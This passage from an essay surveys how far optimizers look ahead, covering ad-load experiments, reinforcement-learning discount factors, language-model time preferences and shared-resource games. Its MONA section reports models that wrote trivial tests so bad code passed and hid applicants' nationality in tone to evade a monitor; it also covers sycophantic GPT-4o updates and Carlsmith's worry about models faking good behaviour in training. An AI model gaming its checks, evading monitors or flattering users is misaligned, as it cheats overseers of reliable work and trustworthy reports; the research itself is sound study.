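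But even the full effect was small compared with the increase in ads. The group with the most ads heard 38 percent more per hour than the control group and listened for about 3 percent less time, so its members still heard roughly a third more ads in total. Advertisers might pay less for the additional ads, and Pandora's agreement with the researchers ruled out a full comparison of costs and benefits. Goli and colleagues warn that a uniform increase might drive away too many listeners. Still, these figures suggest that even a very patient optimizer could have chosen more ads than listeners wanted.

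Pandora could also gain from annoying people, because it sold an ad-free subscription for $4.99 a month. For every 1,000 listeners, an extra ad per hour led to about 1.4 more subscribers at the end of the experiment and 3.4 fewer people listening in the final month. Listeners aged 55 and over were twice as likely as those aged 13 to 24 to respond to more ads by subscribing, while the younger group was more likely to leave.

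LinkedIn's results look more favorable to short tests. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) varied the minimum gap between ads in the mobile app from three posts to nine, with about a million members at each fixed setting. They separated learning from the immediate effect with a version of Google's cookie-day design that used member accounts instead of cookies. More ads raised revenue and lowered the share of ads that people clicked. The additional long-term effects were much smaller than the immediate ones, and total feed activity did not change measurably over the long term.

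But these results cover only about three months, and most of the long-term effects were still growing. Less active members also adapted more slowly. They contribute little to total activity, so a platform that tracked only the total could miss that it was losing them. At Pandora, three months would have been far too short to see the full effect.

Rashid and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets*, found a larger trade-off on an Android app store in Asia. Their experiment compared one to six ads per search over 66 days, with more than five million users. Six ads raised revenue per user by 43 percent, but higher ad loads reduced app installations by up to 5 percent and daily engagement by up to 2.2 percent. People also searched up to 3 percent more, perhaps because they had more trouble finding what they wanted. This would have counted as an improvement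 under a proxy based on the number of searches.

Rashid and Yoganarasimhan then deployed an algorithm that chose the number of ads for each search. It earned about as much revenue as always showing five ads and led to about 3 percent more installations. Its designers had included installations in its objective, so the result doesn't show that an algorithm maximizing only revenue would have protected installations.

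Fewer ads are not always better for users, either. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* describes an experiment by Navdeep Sahni and Charles Zhang on an American search engine in 2017. According to Goli and colleagues' summary, more prominent ads led people to use the search engine more, which suggests that some of the ads gave them useful information.

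### Where short-term and long-term results disagree

Platforms test many changes besides ads. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants largely agreed that a change with a good short-term effect rarely has a bad long-term one. In 95 percent of 200 tests reviewed at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. Patience would therefore not change most product decisions, at least over a few months.

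The exceptions are important for trust. The experts named three areas where reversals are more common, namely content quality, pricing and "hyper monetization" in games, which means extracting so much money from players that they leave. Several published cases concern quality:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed several quality measures from its ranking, including one against clickbait | After one month, people saw about 0.4% more posts and other items | After two years, overall activity was lower |
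| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher |
| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | People put more effort into refining their searches | They came back less often |

An optimizer that relied on one-month tests would have kept the clickbait, while one that looked two years ahead would have removed it, even with no concern for what people read. But the second optimizer would have needed evidence from a two-year experiment, and Sigerson and colleagues could say only that at least seven platforms ever test a single feature for as long as three months. Ordinary usage data are a poor substitute for such experiments. At Pandora, several standard methods of analyzing usage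 data greatly overstated the effect of ads on listening time, and some wrongly implied that more ads would reduce subscriptions.

Some platforms now train their systems to increase *retention*, or how many people come back later. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) explains that this is difficult because return visits are rare, delayed and only partly due to any one recommendation. At Pinterest, a site where people save images and ideas, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) tested a system designed to bring people back to particular items. Over two months, with about 12 million people in each group, the system raised clicks on revisited items by roughly 1 percent. *PinEqualizer* (2026) reports that showing Pinterest users more new content reduces engagement somewhat at first, but that the later gain through retention is larger.

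Definitions of "long-term" vary widely. *SWIM* (2026) tested a new ranking system on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, for seven days and used seven-day retention as its long-term measure. Retention rose by 0.048 percent and time in the app by 0.351 percent. The average user already spent more than two hours a day in the app, so the increase in time was at least 25 seconds a day. A week is too short to tell whether people would later regret the time.

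### Whether people who return are better off

*Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) treats retention as an overall estimate of users' satisfaction. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) cautions that people may also return out of habit or compulsion, or because they have no good alternative. The lack of a good alternative may bring people back to the Android app store, which has over 70 percent of its market.

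There is good evidence that habit matters. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated that self-control problems account for 31 percent of social media use. They paid some people to use their phones less and let others set limits for themselves. Many did, which would make little sense if they were satisfied with their phone use.

People can also stay on a platform mainly because others do. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed American college students for *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while others kept using it, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to give it up. Such a platform could retain its users very well while making many of them worse off.

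Retention is still related to welfare. Pandora's listeners left when the service got worse, and Bing's users came back less often. Retention can respond to many changes in quality even if habit explains much of its overall level. It is a less reliable guide to welfare when a change makes people both more dependent on a service and less satisfied with it. Users can also like something at first that serves them badly. For example, OpenAI withdrew a 2025 update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering.

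Researchers can also ask people what a service is worth to them, instead of watching whether they return. Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, compared Facebook users whom the company had kept free of ads for years with users who saw ads. The two groups placed about the same value on access to Facebook. Ads may therefore do little harm there, or their usefulness may offset the annoyance. But the amount people demand for giving up Facebook can also reflect habit and whether their friends still use it.

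Even something that brings people back may not be profitable. Google's *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025) describes an experiment that removed European news publishers' content from its results for 1 percent of users in eight EU countries. Daily users fell by 0.8 percent, but search ad revenue did not change. Google had an interest in this finding, because publishers want the company to pay for news. If the result is right, an optimizer maximizing retention would keep the news, while one maximizing ad revenue would have no reason to.

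Better predictions about individual users could also weaken the protection they get. Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, withheld certain ads from some users to measure how much those ads reduced their activity. *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025) describes 18 models that use such experiments to estimate each week how sensitive each of hundreds of millions of users is to ads. Snap can then adjust the ads it shows each person, which the paper presents as good for user experience and long-term revenue.

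That may be true on average. But Snap has less reason to limit ads for people who dislike them just as much and would stay anyway. Goli and colleagues describe a later Pandora study with a similar result, in which personalizing the number of ads could raise subscription profits without reducing advertising profits, possibly at listeners' expense.

The same question now arises for AI assistants. According to MBI Deep Dives' *The Misunderstood Utility of Search Ads*, when OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT, it promised to protect users' trust and always to offer a way to avoid ads, including an ad-free paid version. Pandora's experience suggests that a paid version can also give a company a reason to make the free one more annoying. Users would notice extra ads, but they would find it much harder to tell whether an assistant had recommended the best product or the one that earned the assistant's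 owner the most.

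## How far ahead AI systems look, and how much they discount

In the examples so far, the optimizer's discount rate and horizon were given. Greater capability can improve a real AI system's foresight, but how much weight it gives later outcomes depends mainly on the owner's interest rate, the deadline in the instructions, how developers trained the system and the chance that someone will replace it.

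### The owner's rate, the deadline and the chance of replacement

A system told to maximize the present value of a company's profit needs a discount rate, and would normally use the company's own. In the early 1990s, the economists James Poterba and Lawrence Summers surveyed chief executives of large American companies and found that the executives required an average return of 12.2 percent a year after inflation on new investments. At that rate, the return on the warehouse refit is worth $8.2 million today, less than the refit's cost, so the system would skip it no matter how well it predicted the injuries.

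Instructions can also set a horizon. A system told to make as much profit as possible this financial year would not refit even the first aisle, because that would cost far more than it saved in a year. If the goal were instead the company's market value at the end of the year, the system would have some reason to protect the workers, because investors who knew the workers were healthy would pay more for the company's later profits. But it would also have a reason to hide injuries from investors.

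Replacement matters only if the system's goal covers just the results it achieves while in charge. Suppose the contractor has a 50 percent chance of switching to another model each year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the refit's return is worth only about $0.9 million to the system. If the goal is the contractor's profit whoever runs the warehouse, the return is still worth $20 million. Developers change their models often. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

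### What a discount factor of 0.99 means

With a discount factor of γ, reinforcement learning favors actions with a high total of

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …,

where R₁ is the reward after the next step, R₂ the reward after the one following, and so on. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), known as the *effective horizon*. For γ = 0.99 this is 100 steps. It is not a sharp cut-off, since a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37 percent of its full size, but one 500 steps away counts for only 0.7 percent.

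How patient this makes a system depends on how much time passes between steps:

| Time between steps | Effective horizon at γ = 0.99 | Weight on a reward one year away | Equivalent yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 100 years | 99% | 1% |
| One month | 8 years | 89% | 13% |
| One week | 2 years | 59% | 69% |
| One day | 100 days | 2.6% | 3,800% |

The same discount factor that conserved fish in a simulation with one decision a year would therefore lead a system that makes monthly decisions to skip the refit. A system that makes hourly decisions would need a discount factor of about 0.999994 to discount the future by 5 percent a year.

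A modest increase in the discount factor, γ, can also make the outcome worse for workers. Suppose keeping an experienced crew saves $1 million in hiring costs now and brings in $10 million five steps later. Replacing it with temporary workers brings in $3 million at the next step. At γ = 0.2 the system keeps the crew for the immediate saving, at 0.5 it replaces the crew, and at 0.9 it keeps the crew. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with the same pattern, in which an agent makes one choice at very low and very high discount factors and the other choice in between.

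Engineers often choose the discount factor for reasons unrelated to how much anyone values the future. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), discount factors above the default of 0.99 made long-range planning easier but learning less stable. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the task should ideally determine the factor, but that lowering it makes training more stable even when the task involves no discounting. A system can therefore discount the future more heavily than its owner does.

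By contrast, nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ = 1, which means no discounting, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). The model often gets a single reward at the end, for example for a correct answer. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that a lower factor would shrink the reward that the training is meant to increase. If each token, or piece of a word, counts as a step, then at γ = 0.99 the reward for a correct 1,000-token answer would shrink to about 0.004 percent of its size.

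Some researchers use a lower discount factor so that models finish sooner. In *GEM* (2025), a model learned to guess a number between 1 and 50 in fewer turns when later rewards counted for less. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports shorter answers with no loss of accuracy.

But γ = 1 does not make a language model optimize for next year's outcomes. Training consists of *episodes*, each a complete attempt at a task, and the model gets no reward for anything that happens after the episode ends. For example, a coding agent might work for an hour and be rewarded if the program passes some tests. Within that hour, later rewards count as much as earlier ones. If the code is so tangled that nobody can maintain it next year, the reward stays the same, unless the person or program grading it anticipates the problem.

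### When a shorter plan earns more

Even an agent whose success depends on distant rewards may do better by planning less far ahead. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the discount factor that defines success from the one an agent uses to plan. If the agent learned how the world works from only a few observations, a long plan relies on many uncertain predictions, and a strategy can look best by luck. This is *overfitting*, as when a statistician fits a complicated curve to a few points.

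Jiang and colleagues prove that a lower planning factor reduces the number of strategies that could be optimal. Suppose an agent faces ten possible situations with two actions in each, which allows 1,024 strategies, and it knows all the rewards but not where its actions lead. At a factor of zero, only one strategy can be optimal (ignoring ties), which is to take the highest immediate reward every time. As the factor approaches 1, at least 256 strategies can be optimal.

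They then generated 1,000 random problems of this size and scored the agents with a discount factor of 0.99. The agents learned from between 5 and 50 short runs. The best discount factor for planning was on average well below 0.99, and it rose as the agents got more data. In another test, the agent had an accurate simulator but could simulate only a limited number of possible futures. It did best by looking an intermediate number of steps ahead, and this number grew when it could simulate more futures.

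Later work extends the result. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) finds that short horizons can be especially useful when an agent sees only part of its situation. A warehouse system is in this position if its data include parcels and reported injuries but not sore backs. *HaM-World* (2026) varied how far ahead a planner looked on four simulated control tasks. The planner did best looking 6 to 14 steps ahead. At 20 steps, its results on three of the tasks were 9 to 86 percent worse than at its usual setting of six.

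Better short-term prediction does not always improve long-range planning, either. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three learned models of a simple navigation task. The model with the most accurate next-step predictions was the worst for planning a route to a distant goal, though the paper cautions that this may be specific to the task and the planner.

These results give the strongest reason to expect capable systems to be more farsighted. More data and computing power let an agent plan usefully over longer periods, so a system with ten years of injury records could justify a refit that would be a gamble with only ten weeks of records. But the system's goal still limits how far ahead it looks.

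### Long tasks and distant results

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely cited measure called a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's time horizon measures how much work a model can finish, which is different from the horizon in an optimizer's goal, because a model can finish a long piece of work without giving any weight to what happens afterwards.

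For example, a model might write a scheduling program for the warehouse that would take a person two weeks to write, and earn its training reward when the program passes its tests. Whether the schedule injures anyone next year does not affect that reward. Conversely, a ten-line program that stops all fishing whenever the fish stock falls below a fixed level could carry out a very patient policy, although it could not finish any of METR's longer tasks. Being able to do long tasks probably helps a system pursue a distant goal once it has one, because it can keep a complicated plan on track.

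### How language models trade off sooner and later rewards

Researchers have also given language models the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure people's patience. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found that the models they tested discounted later rewards three to eight times less steeply than people did. The usual formula values a reward A after D days at A/(1 + kD), where k measures how steeply someone discounts. With k at about 0.013, as for the people in the comparison, $100 in 180 days is worth about $30 now. For the models, it would be worth about $56 to $77.

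Even $77 implies a required return of 29 percent over six months, far above the 10 percent a year at which the refit broke even. Neither comparison is strong evidence, though, because the questionnaire asks about small personal rewards, and a model's answers may reflect its training text more than how it would run a warehouse. The answers were also unstable. Reasoning step by step before answering made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

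Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether 30 models could take a deadline into account. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but a small Qwen model, the main subject of the study, chose the larger sum about half the time. Only leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI chose correctly in 95 to 100 percent of cases, and the smaller Claude models among them used a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

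So the more capable models were better at ignoring rewards that came too late to count. This is bad for the warehouse if the instructions set a short deadline. A weak model might still refit the aisles by mistake, but a strong one would ignore the benefit because it arrives after the deadline.

Prompts can also shift these preferences. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-Reasoner chose later rewards when a prompt encouraged them to focus on the future. Rios-Sialer and colleagues directly changed the Qwen model's internal activity, which raised the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4. A stronger change made the model's writing worse. These results and the gossip experiment, in which agents responded to discount factors they were given,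 suggest that the patience of current models is fairly easy to change without retraining.

### Feedback before the consequences are known

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew for being too flattering. The updated model also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

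Among other changes, the GPT‑4o update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but users in A/B tests seemed to like it, so the company released it. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

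OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up reward. But the case illustrates the difference between foresight and patience. Users click the thumb shortly after reading an answer, before acting on the advice. Better prediction of those clicks would have given the model no incentive to flatter less. OpenAI, which had much more to lose over the following years than the reward signal reflected, reversed the update.

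Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested how delaying customers' ratings affects chatbots trained on them. They trained shopping chatbots to answer questions about products whose features the customer could not see. One version used standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with the customer rating the chatbot straight after the conversation. For the other, a language model first simulated what would happen after the customer's decision, such as the discovery that a new television lacked the required 8K resolution, and the customer then gave the rating. In both cases, another language model played the customer.

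The researchers then recruited 200 people to try chatbots trained from the same model, Llama-3-8B. Buyers rated the service once before and once after learning whether the product met their requirements:

| | Rated immediately (RLHF) | Rated after simulated consequences (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
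| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

True utility is −1 if the product fails the customer's requirement and 0 if the customer buys nothing. If the product meets the requirement, true utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. The RLHF chatbot left customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing, but before they found out, they were as satisfied as the other group.

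Both chatbots began with the same abilities, so the improvement came from the timing of the rating. This is good evidence that developers can make a system serve later interests without making it more capable. But the evidence covers only consequences that a customer would discover and a simulator can predict. A buyer will notice a television's resolution, but simulated feedback wouldn't help someone buying a vitamin pill if neither the buyer nor the simulator could tell whether the pill worked. The chatbot was also learning from customers' satisfaction. If its reward had been the shop's profit, a later rating would have protected customers only to the extent that their disappointment cost the shop money.

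### Why some researchers want myopic training

To protect workers for the sake of later profit, a system has to learn from rewards that arrive many steps after its actions. Some safety researchers want to avoid such training, because it can also teach a system to cheat in several stages. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, showed this with a language model that wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very easy tests, and then bad code that passed them.

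In another of their experiments, a model rewrote simulated loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. The model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality found nothing.

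MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training rewards each action with its immediate reward plus a score for how useful an overseer expects it to be later, and ignores all rewards from later steps. This is equivalent to a discount factor of zero, with the overseer supplying the foresight. The programming model therefore gets no extra reward for writing an easy test that bad code later passes. Trained this way, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code, and the loan model's decisions no longer depended on nationality.

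Under MONA, the overseer has to judge the plan without seeing its results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the later decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the hidden signals returned. They therefore think that feedback based on consequences, as in RLHS, would be riskier for future superhuman systems. They acknowledge that MONA does not prevent flattery, because a model can flatter someone in a single answer.

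A warehouse system trained with MONA would refit an aisle if its overseer approved of the refit strongly enough. An overseer who cared about the workers could reward it for refitting the last two aisles too, where the pain never affects profit. Workers' protection would then depend on the overseer's values and foresight, not on the system's own interest in later profit. However, the system would not learn good long-term plans that its overseer failed to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor well enough.

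### Whether developers will build long-term optimizers

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that most of AI's power would come from systems with short-term goals. People can check an AI engineer's design on its own merits, but nobody could assess an AI chief executive's strategy until it had played out over years, so the AI's owners would have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman accept that such an AI may be possible, but doubt that it would do much better than a human executive with short-term AI advisers. They think the world is chaotic, so beyond some point even a brilliant planner can't predict events better than a simple rule of thumb.

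They also cite Swedish data showing that the heads of large companies had scored lower than doctors on army cognitive tests but earned about three times as much. This is weak evidence about AI, whose abilities may lie far outside the human range. Their observation that reinforcement learning had had little success outside games and other simple settings is now out of date, since it has become a standard part of training language models.

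The argument from chaos is better, but it applies more to some predictions than to others. Nobody can predict what a competitor will do in twelve years, but factory inspectors could see by 1930 that long exposure to asbestos scarred most workers' lungs. Protecting workers, customers or fish often depends on predicting averages over large numbers, which can be possible even when individual events are unpredictable.

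In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects strong incentives to train AI systems for long-term goals, such as making a company as profitable as possible in a year. He argues that even efforts to make AI harmless push in this direction, because a developer wants a model to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb would not go off for ten years. He worries that such training makes a model more likely to care about what happens after its training episode, which could give it a reason to fake good behavior during training.

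Carlsmith also thinks people could often achieve long-term goals with short-term systems. Suppose someone wants to earn a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, and can recognize a good next step but can't think of one. An AI that cares only about the immediate rating of each suggestion might help them earn the money. The ratings must be reliable, because an AI that could fool its user would be rewarded for plans that only looked good. He suspects people may train long-term optimizers anyway, partly because short-term systems might not be competitive.

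On this evidence, Carlsmith's forecast seems more likely than Barak and Edelman's, since owners want results that take months or years. But the goals he has in mind may still be too short-term to protect the workers. A system whose goal is the year's profit could gain by spending January weakening the injury reports that its owner will read in December, but it would gain nothing from refitting the aisles, which takes more than ten years to pay for itself.

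## Competition: does it select for short-sighted or patient optimizers?

A company can give its AI system a low discount rate and a distant horizon, but its rivals may not do the same. Whether the patient system does better than a less patient one depends heavily on what they are competing for. If both draw on the same stock, the less patient system gets part of whatever the patient one leaves, whereas a system that owns its own capital keeps what it saves.

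### Two countries fishing the same sea

Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, worked out what two countries would do if they shared a stock of fish. In their model, if the fleets leave a fraction y of the natural stock in the sea, it grows to a fraction yᵅ by the next season. With α = 0.5, a quarter of the natural stock grows back to half. Each country values a catch of c at ln c, so an extra tonne matters more to it when its catch is small. It discounts the value of future catches by a factor of β per season. It responds only to the present size of the stock, so it never punishes the other country for last year's catch.

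Each country's best catch is then (1 − αβ)/(αβ) times what remains after both have fished. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.95, this ratio is about 1.105. If the countries managed the stock jointly, their total catch would be 1.105 times the remainder, leaving 1/(1 + 1.105), or 47.5 percent of the stock. As rivals, each takes 1.105 times the remainder, so they leave only 1/(1 + 2 × 1.105), or 31.1 percent. With α = 0.5, the long-run stock as a fraction of its natural level equals the fraction left each season, so it is also 47.5 percent under joint management and 31.1 percent under rivalry.

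Perfect patience doesn't close this gap. With β = 1, joint managers would keep half the natural stock and two rivals a third. The same calculation works for more countries:

| Countries fishing as rivals | Long-run stock at β = 0.5 | At β = 0.95 | At β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, or any number under joint management | 25% | 47.5% | 50% |
| Two | 14% | 31% | 33% |
| Five | 6% | 15% | 17% |
| Ten | 3% | 8% | 9% |

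A single owner who values next season half as much as this one leaves more fish in the sea than five perfectly patient rivals do, because the owner gets the whole return from the fish left behind.

Rivalry can also favor the less patient country. Da Costa (2025), in *Fishing is not an easy game*, gives the formula for countries with different discount factors. In a sea with a natural stock of 100,000 tonnes, it implies the following long-run catches per season:

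| | First country's catch | Second country's catch |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient (β = 0.95) | 10,700 tonnes | 10,700 tonnes |
| First patient, second impatient (β = 0.5) | 4,200 tonnes | 11,500 tonnes |
| Both impatient | 6,100 tonnes | 6,100 tonnes |

An impatient country catches more fish than a patient one would in its place, whether the other country is patient or impatient. If governments judged fishery managers by their catch relative to the other country's, they would keep replacing patient managers with impatient ones until both countries caught less than before.

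Foresight can make the rivalry worse. *Resource Extraction under Heterogeneous Growth in Demand* (Masoudi and Santugini, 2014) models rival countries whose demand for fish grows. A country that expects its own demand to rise fishes less now, but its rival fishes more because it expects fewer fish to be left later. Under joint management, both would fish less.

But the size of the gap depends on how the stock grows. Levhari and Mirman also consider a stock that multiplies by a constant factor each season, with no upper limit. At β = 0.95, joint managers would let it grow forever if the factor was above 1.053, while two rivals would do so only if it was above 1.105. A stock that grows by 8 percent a season would therefore keep growing under joint management but die out under rivalry. As β approaches 1, both thresholds fall to 1, so rivals who were patient enough would avoid extinction in this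 case.

### Restraint backed by threats

The fish war leaves out retaliation. The *folk theorem*, a family of results in game theory, covers players who meet repeatedly and can respond to each other's past actions. If they are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold it down to. Two countries could agree to fish at the joint level and threaten to fish without restraint if either one cheats. In the fish war with α = 0.5, the threat of returning forever to the catches they would take as rivals deters cheating at any discount factor above about 0.55.

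This makes patience look much more useful, but the theorem also requires that the players expect the relationship to continue, can detect cheating, and are willing to carry out a punishment that reduces their own catch too. If they know which season is the last, they have no reason to hold back in it, and restraint then breaks down in the earlier seasons as well. Even when all these conditions hold, the theorem shows only that restraint is possible. Unrestrained fishing is still an equilibrium, and patient players may be stuck in it.

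Cooperation is also harder to sustain with more players. *Fishing as a Supergame* (Hannesson, 1997) modeled fleets that maximize profit and find out about cheating after one season. They respond by fishing the stock down until further fishing is unprofitable. A cheat keeps the whole gain from cheating, but everyone shares the later loss, so cheating is more tempting when there are more players. For one slow-growing stock with low fishing costs, cooperation could survive with at most 2 players at a discount factor of 0.9, 3 at 0.95 and 15 at 0.99. Higher fishing costs or faster growth roughly doubled these limits.

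In Hannesson's examples, even a modest cost advantage could reduce the maximum number of players able to sustain cooperation to little more than two. A fleet that can fish more cheaply than the rest may prefer to push the stock so low that nobody else can make money. An AI system that became much better at fishing than its competitors would therefore have less reason to keep an agreement with them, however patient it was.

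Cave (1987) found in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* that threats could improve the outcome of the fish war itself, although repeated or severe cheating limited later cooperation. Agreements between AI agents can also break down, as truces did in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business.

Restraint between rivals can harm outsiders. Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) let simple learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a rival that undercut them. The patience that would let two AI-run fleets avoid overfishing could also let two AI-run shops overcharge their customers.

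### Language models as fishers

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim to test whether groups of language-model agents could manage a shared resource. In the fishing version, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, learn what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but the fishery collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. Two other versions replace the fish with pasture and clean water.

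If the agents empty the lake in the first month, they get an average of 20 tons each, whereas taking 10 tons each a month lets the lake refill every time and gives each agent 120 tons over the year. Most of the 15 models tested in 2024 still destroyed the resource, often in the first month. The best, GPT-4o, preserved it for all 12 months in 53 percent of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 47 percent and GPT-4 Turbo at 40 percent.

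Competition was only part of the reason. When Piatti and colleagues asked the models to choose a catch without group interaction, the models chose a sustainable one at most 30 percent of the time. Scores on this test accounted for 92 percent of the variation in how long the models' groups survived. Telling the agents that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount added four months to the average survival time. This gave the agents information without changing their goal, so the original failures look mostly like poor foresight.

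Rivalry still mattered. Agents in the better groups overused the resource about a fifth more when they couldn't talk to each other. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a newcomer arrived with instructions to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 percent. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, but the others persuaded it to take less.

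### Learners, kings and lawmakers

More recent experiments better separate the effects of rivalry from those of poor foresight. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) rebuilt the GovSim fishery for simple reinforcement learners that keep a table of the reward each catch has led to. With five ordinary learners, each trained on its own catch, the lake collapsed in the first month. Their discount factor was 0.9, at which 10 tons a month forever is worth 100 tons, far more than the 20 tons each got. They were patient enough to conserve the fish, but each learned as if the others were just part of its environment.

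Kant-Q instead learns only from steps in which every agent happened to choose the same catch. In effect, each agent learns which catch would be best for it if everyone took the same amount. When the agents also used a shared random seed to try the same catches at the same time, groups of up to 200 sustained the lake and caught 120 tons each. But the method assumes that everyone else uses it. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that a Kant-Q agent neither detects nor punishes a defector, so a single fleet that overfishes could exploit the rest.

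The ordinary learners could see only how many fish were left, so they couldn't punish a particular catch. In a separate two-player game, they could also see each other's last move but still learned to defect every time, which shows that learners may not discover retaliation even when it is possible.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) varies who holds power among four agents sharing a pool. The pool starts at $120, and whatever is left after each of 12 rounds doubles, up to $120. In the equal version, all four agents choose at once, with the same cap on how much each can take. A "boss" has the same cap but chooses after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last but can take everything that remains. Agents earn points for what they take and for what they leave in the pool.

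| Model | Runs survived, equal agents | With a boss | With a king | Average points per agent, equal agents | Points for all four agents together, with a king |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 263 | 953 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 231 | 185 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 258 | 42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 230 | 62 |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 232 | 551 |
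| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 153 | 54 |

The last two columns suggest that most of the kings served their own interests badly. With four of the six models, the whole group earned less under a king than a single agent earned among equals, so even a king that received every point would have done better by holding back. The two models whose pools survived under a king behaved more like farsighted optimizers with a deadline. In the runs Borah describes where the pool survived, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little until the final round, then took a large share.

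Rules can replace some of the missing restraint. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents in a GovSim fishery write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. An approved law could cap catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or expel a member. When there were enough fish for everyone, the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5 to 75 percent, though the increase was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. When the lake could no longer feed all five agents, lawmaking raised the share only from zero to 2.5 percent.

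The agents proposed laws that would have reduced the number of agents to feed, but usually voted them down. Rehm took one such law and varied only the timing of the expulsion. The law passed 8 percent of the time when a preview named the agent to be expelled, and 55 percent of the time when the expulsion would come later. Giving the community a reserve of 100 units raised survival without starvation to 27.5 percent, mostly because the agents shared out the reserve instead of expelling anyone.

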